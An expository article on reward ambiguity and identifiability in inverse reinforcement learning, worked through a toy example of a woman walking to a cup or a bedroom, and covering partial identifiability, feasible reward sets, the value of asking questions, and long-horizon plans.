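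People also give bad answers. If the woman's choices are twice as noisy as assumed (λ = 2), a step from cell 4 gives 0.16 bits instead of 0.47, and a learner unaware of this will give her steps too much weight. Bajgar and colleagues assume the noise level is known in their work on active IRL. Villin and colleagues do the same in their main analysis, but they also show that a wrong assumption about the demonstrator adds an error proportional to how far her behaviour is from optimal.

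Asking her directly whether she wants the cup or the bedroom avoids much of this. If she misunderstands the question 5% of the time, her answer gives 0.71 bits of information, more than a step from any cell does. Repeating the question helps only if her mistakes are independent, in which case two matching answers would favour one goal by 361 to 1. But if she thinks "the bedroom" means the room where the cup is now, she will give the same wrong answer every time, and the odds will stay at the 19 to 1 from her first answer.

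## Whether the learner needs to know the goal at all

A robot that only has to keep the floor clear between the sofa and the table doesn't need to know where the woman is going, because she takes the same route there whether she wants the cup or the bedroom. So a learner can leave the goal undecided if the difference doesn't affect what it has to do.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about IRL in general. The inferred reward needn't match a demonstrator's true intentions if a robot only has to imitate her and the reward helps it do so, but the match is crucial if the purpose is to understand what she wants.

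### What a use of the reward can tolerate

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines reward ambiguity formally. It describes a source of data as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data it would produce, such as a policy or a distribution of recordings. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this data can separate the two rewards. The function therefore sorts all possible rewards into classes whose members produce the same data. Even with unlimited data, a learner can identify only the class that contains the true reward.

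They describe a use of the reward as a function g, which might take a reward and return the best action in some place. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if, for all pairs of rewards,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2) .$$

The learner may then pick any member of the class, because they all lead to the same output.

Suppose the recordings on the line follow the woman from cell 0 until she reaches cell 3 and include no terminal action. The cup and the bedroom are then in the same class, along with goals at cells 4 and 5 and at every cell to the right of the bedroom.

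| Use | If she wants the cup | If she wants the bedroom | Does the use tolerate the ambiguity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict her steps at cells 0 to 2 | Right, with probability 0.881 | Right, with probability 0.881 | Yes |
| Choose a robot's first three steps from cell 0 | Right | Right | Yes |
| Choose a robot's action at cell 3 | End | Right | No |
| Choose a robot's first step from cell 8 | Left | Left | No, because a goal at cell 10 is in the same class |

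The last row shows why the definition covers all pairs. A designer who compared only the cup and the bedroom would wrongly conclude that a robot can safely start from cell 8.

Ambiguity in the data also carries over to anything the learner computes from it. Cutting the end off a complete recording can produce one that stops at cell 3, so the short recording can't be less ambiguous than the complete one. A better algorithm doesn't change this, because it has only the short recording to work with.

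Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together are less ambiguous than either alone if each separates some rewards that the other doesn't. On the line, recordings that start at cell 0 and stop at cell 3 leave every goal from cell 3 rightwards possible. Recordings that start at cell 8 and stop at cell 6 leave every goal from cell 6 leftwards possible. If she wants the same thing each time, only cells 3, 4, 5 and 6 remain, and these still include both the cup and the bedroom.

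The woman's judgements of whole trajectories would be a more useful addition. Suppose she compares two recordings, one ending at cell 3 and the other at cell 6. If she wants the cup, their total rewards are 7 and −6. If she wants the bedroom, they are −3 and 4. In the noisy model of comparisons that Skalse and colleagues analyse, with λ = 1, she is about 1,100 times as likely to choose the shorter recording if she wants the cup as if she wants the bedroom. Unlimited noisy comparisons between all possible pieces of trajectory would determine the reward for every step that can happen. Comparisons without noise would reveal less, because how often she makes a mistake shows how far apart the two totals are.

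### What a full policy would settle

Skalse and colleagues prove that the full policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator determines the reward except for two kinds of change. The first is potential shaping. The second applies to rewards that depend on where a step leads. The learner can raise the reward for one outcome of an action and lower it for another, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Neither change affects the ranking of policies in the environment where the learner observed the demonstrator, so Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity unproblematic there. The full policy of an optimal demonstrator leaves the reward more ambiguous, but the learner can still work out optimal behaviour from it, provided that the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the equally good actions.

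The cup and the bedroom don't differ in either of these harmless ways, because they require opposite moves at cell 4. They tie on the line because the recordings leave out some cells, and perfect data would distinguish them.

Even complete recordings can leave cells out. An optimal demonstrator who wants the cup never enters cell 4, and Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in states she doesn't visit only has to be low enough that she had no reason to go there. If she ends at cell 3 for a reward of 10, ending at cell 6 could still give her any reward up to 13, because the three extra steps would take 3 off her total. So her choice shows that she prefers the cup from where she stood, but she may also want the bedroom.

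The remaining ambiguity in the reward is harmless if the robot also starts at cell 0, but not if it starts at cell 5. From there, if the bedroom is worth 12, the robot should go to the bedroom for a total of 11 rather than to the cup for a total of 8. Recordings of a noisy demonstrator would eventually resolve the ambiguity, since with a terminal action she steps from cell 3 to cell 4 by mistake in more than one recording in ten.

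These theorems assume unlimited data and a correct model of the demonstrator. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and note that real people are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational. Even if an application can tolerate the ambiguity that remains with unlimited data, it can still go wrong when the learner has only five recorded demonstrations.

### The same reward in a different place

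The reassuring results also apply only in the setting where the reward was learned. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned under one discount factor comes with no guarantee under another, however close, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. The same holds for any change in the transitions.

The flat shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward for the cup includes a potential of 1,000 on the rug. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is then 900 for a step from the sofa onto the rug, −990 for a step from the rug to the table, and −1,000 for a step from the rug back to the sofa. The direct walk to the cup still has a discounted total of 9 and remains the best choice. But if a robot uses these same rewards with a discount factor of 0.89, the walk totals 18.9 and pacing between the sofa and the rug forever totals 48.1, so the robot would never fetch the cup.

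A change in the transitions can cause a similar problem. Every step in the flat succeeds, so the data don't constrain the reward for a failed step. If the floor becomes slippery, the robot may start to act on that unconstrained reward. This problem arises only if the reward can depend on a step's outcome, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge.

The theorems are about the worst reward in the class. An algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards wouldn't pick a potential of 1,000, but then that bias, rather than the data, protects the robot.

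Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, look for data that would remove this freedom. They want to predict what people will do after their surroundings change, a problem economists know from Robert Lucas's warning that people's decision rules shift when policy does. Their demonstrator is noisy because she gets a small bonus for keeping her choices random, with weight λ. They prove that for any policy π and any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces both that policy and those values:

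$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') .$$

The demonstrator's policy does not constrain the value function v. An action can be attractive because it gives a high immediate reward or because it leads to a state with high value, and her choice probabilities depend only on the sum of the two.

A second policy can separate these parts. Suppose the learner also observes the woman when she is more impatient, or in a rearranged flat, and her reward is the same. The equation then holds twice with the same left-hand side. Subtracting one version from the other removes the reward and leaves linear equations for the two value functions. If the two situations differ enough, these equations determine the values, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of situations *value-distinguishing*.

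Two discount factors don't always meet this condition. On an endless line where she must step left or right at every moment and can never finish, she stands on an even-numbered cell every second step whatever she does. A bonus of 1 for every step from an even cell would therefore never affect her choices, and no discount factor would reveal it. In the flat, if a step against the end wall leaves her where she is, she no longer has to alternate between even and odd cells, and two discount factors are enough.

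In practice, the two situations should also differ clearly. Cao and colleagues warn that the linear equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated probabilities don't cause large errors in the reward. Two nearly equal discount factors would probably not meet this requirement.

None of this helps when the recordings stop at cell 3, because the method starts from the whole policy, which the learner can estimate only if it sees every state many times. The proofs also show that no learner can identify the reward of a state the demonstrator cannot reach.

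### Keeping every compatible reward

Some methods leave the ambiguity unresolved and return every reward that fits the demonstrations, called the *feasible reward set*. Ng and Russell's inequality already describes such a set for an optimal demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several imperfect demonstrators.

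Their learner needs no model of how people make mistakes. It needs only a bound ε for each demonstrator, the most that her behaviour may fall short of the best possible total. A reward stays in the set if it keeps every demonstrator within her bound:

$$\max_{d} r^{\top}d-r^{\top}d_k\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every demonstrator }k .$$

Here d_k lists how often demonstrator k takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, and r is the list of rewards. Each demonstrator adds a condition, so the set can shrink but never grow. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks if a new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to her bound, on actions that nobody has shown before. They also show that demonstrations from many mediocre demonstrators, with no good one among them, can identify the right rewards if together they cover enough of the environment.

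The researchers tested this in a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew where only one portal led and ignored the others. The researchers measured how much the truly best behaviour loses under the learned reward, where 0 is perfect. This loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats whatever the demonstrators do often as desirable. In a second test, a small language model learned to judge arithmetic solutions from five demonstrators who each knew one of five tools. It rated the correct solution higher than a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

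On the line, a recording cut off at cell 3 leaves both goals in the set, and another recording of the same three steps adds no new condition. If the woman visibly ends the episode at cell 3, the bounds on her shortfall matter. With the bedroom as her goal, she would collect −3 when she could have had 4, a shortfall of 7. A learner that knows she never falls more than 5 short can rule out the bedroom, while one that allows for a shortfall of 8 has to keep it. The bounds may not be known, and Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually.

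Returning a set of rewards preserves the ambiguity, but a robot that needs a single reward still has to choose from it. The set normally includes useless members, such as a reward that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues pick the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, and optionally penalise rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal. Both rules are sensible for portals, where the demonstrators' coverage is what matters. On the line, they replace the ambiguity with a guess in favour of the cup, the nearer goal. Reward at cell 6 does not improve the demonstrators' score because none of them goes there, and the penalty applies to rewards that make stepping right at cell 3 look optimal because nobody has been seen doing it.

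### Stopping, going on or asking

A robot can follow the woman's route to cell 3 without knowing her goal, but it must then decide whether to stop or continue. Suppose it does the task for her with the same rewards: 10 for ending at her goal, 0 for ending anywhere else, and −1 per step. It has seen only recordings that stop at cell 3, and it considers the two goals equally likely.

| Action at cell 3 | If she wants the cup | If she wants the bedroom | Average |
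|---|---|---|---|
| End there | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Go on to cell 6 and end there | −3 | 7 | 2 |
| Ask, then do what she wants | 10 | 7 | 8.5, minus the cost of asking |

Asking is the best choice if the penalty for asking is less than that of 3.5 steps. If the robot can't ask, it should stop at the cup, since going on takes three more steps and is no more likely to be right. Stopping at cell 4 or 5 would be worse than stopping at either goal, because it satisfies neither.

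The result depends on the probability p that she wants the bedroom. Ending is worth 10(1 − p) and going on is worth 10p − 3, so the two are equal at p = 0.65. A reliable answer is worth at most the smaller of 7p and 13(1 − p).

| Probability of the bedroom | Example | Best action without asking | Most an answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Even odds, then a clean ending at cell 3 | End | 0.007 |
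| 5.9% | Even odds, then an ending that may be a cut-off | End | 0.41 |
| 50% | Even odds and no ending | End | 3.5 |
| 65% | Ending and going on are equally good | Either | 4.55 |
| 90% | A household that usually takes cups to the bedroom | Go on | 1.3 |
| 99% | A household that nearly always does | Go on | 0.13 |

An answer is worth most at 65%, although the learner's uncertainty in bits is greatest at 50%. An observation can also give the learner information without being of any use for its decision. If the learner puts 95% on the bedroom, watching her take one step from cell 4 gives it 0.10 bits on average. But even a step left lowers the probability of the bedroom only to 72%, so the robot would go on to the bedroom whatever she did.

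An unreliable answer is worth less, but often still enough to justify asking. If she misunderstands the question 5% of the time, asking when the two goals are equally likely is worth 3 instead of 3.5. Watching one step from cell 4 is worth 2.3, not counting the effort of arranging it.

The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that both goals have a reward of 10. Raising the bedroom's reward to 30 wouldn't change her first three steps, but going on would then be worth 12 on average and ending would still be worth 5, so the robot would make the opposite choice. A learner that acts under uncertainty therefore still faces the ambiguity, because it has to know how much each goal matters and the recordings don't show that either.

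A learner that has only a set of possible rewards, without probabilities, can't average over them, but it could choose the action with the best worst case. Ending has a worst case of 0, going on has −3, and asking has 7 minus the penalty for asking. The robot would therefore ask whenever the penalty is below 7, which is twice the limit for the robot with even odds. This caution is reasonable when a wrong ending does real harm, but it would be annoying if the robot applied it to every cup.

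### Long plans in short records

When the environment is a line of a few cells, someone can usually ask what the goal is. Steinhardt and Evans argued in 2017 that the problem is much harder when a learner tries to infer human values from everyday records. They think IRL is promising overall, but they expect it to have trouble with plans that take longer than the recordings.

The available data is part of the problem. Internet services hold short snapshots of many people but few long records of any one person. If two people do different things on the same day, they may have different plans, or they may be at different stages of the same plan. The long records that do exist have systematic gaps. A service may log that a student reads course notes every evening but miss the exam she passes and the internship she gets as a result. Because the record omits her goal, a learner may conclude that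 she likes reading course notes.

A longer record doesn't necessarily solve this. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the plan works would push it below 99%. A learner that selects the more accurate model would then infer the wrong motive.

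The line has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A learner that wrongly assumes the goal is the bedroom expects four steps to the right. If the woman takes three and then ends the episode, three of its four predictions are correct. The model looks decent by that count but poor by likelihood, because assuming the bedroom makes the ending about 980 times less probable than assuming the cup does.

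Steinhardt and Evans consider a similar objection. The way someone studies may reveal that she is preparing for something, so a model with the right goal should predict the details better and score higher on a finer measure. They call this reasonable but point to language modelling, where models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models built on grammatical trees. Large language models have since become much better at predicting text without built-in trees. They may have learned grammar from the text, though, so the comparison is a reason for caution about hand-built explanations more than proof that a model with the right goal will predict worse.

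Recording how an activity ends helps less with long plans than it does on the line. When the student closes her notes at ten in the evening, she has chosen to stop only for the day. A learner that treats this as completing her goal will become more confident that she wanted to read notes. The useful ending comes on day 100, so a learner that sees only short snapshots would need some sign that her plan is unfinished.

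Prior knowledge seems better suited to the problem. If a few hundred people let researchers follow them for a year, the researchers could learn how often evenings with course notes lead to an exam. A learner could then apply those frequencies to millions of snapshots. Steinhardt and Evans say that demographic and other side information might help, but doubt it will be enough in general.

Asking a person about their goal can replace months of observation. The student can say that she has an exam in June, and a learner could ask whether she would keep reading if the university cancelled it. It is hard to question everyone in a large dataset, and people don't always know what they are working towards. But the learner can limit its questions to cases where the answer would change what it does.

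Steinhardt and Evans similarly suggest finding the few predictions that depend closely on the reward and concentrating on getting those right. On the line, the prediction to get right is the choice at cell 3. Rohin Shah, who reposted their essay in a series on value learning, adds that the worry about short records would disappear if the learner had a person's entire policy. That would include what the student does with her evenings after the exam. A system would need to know this to plan her summer, but not to find tonight's notes.
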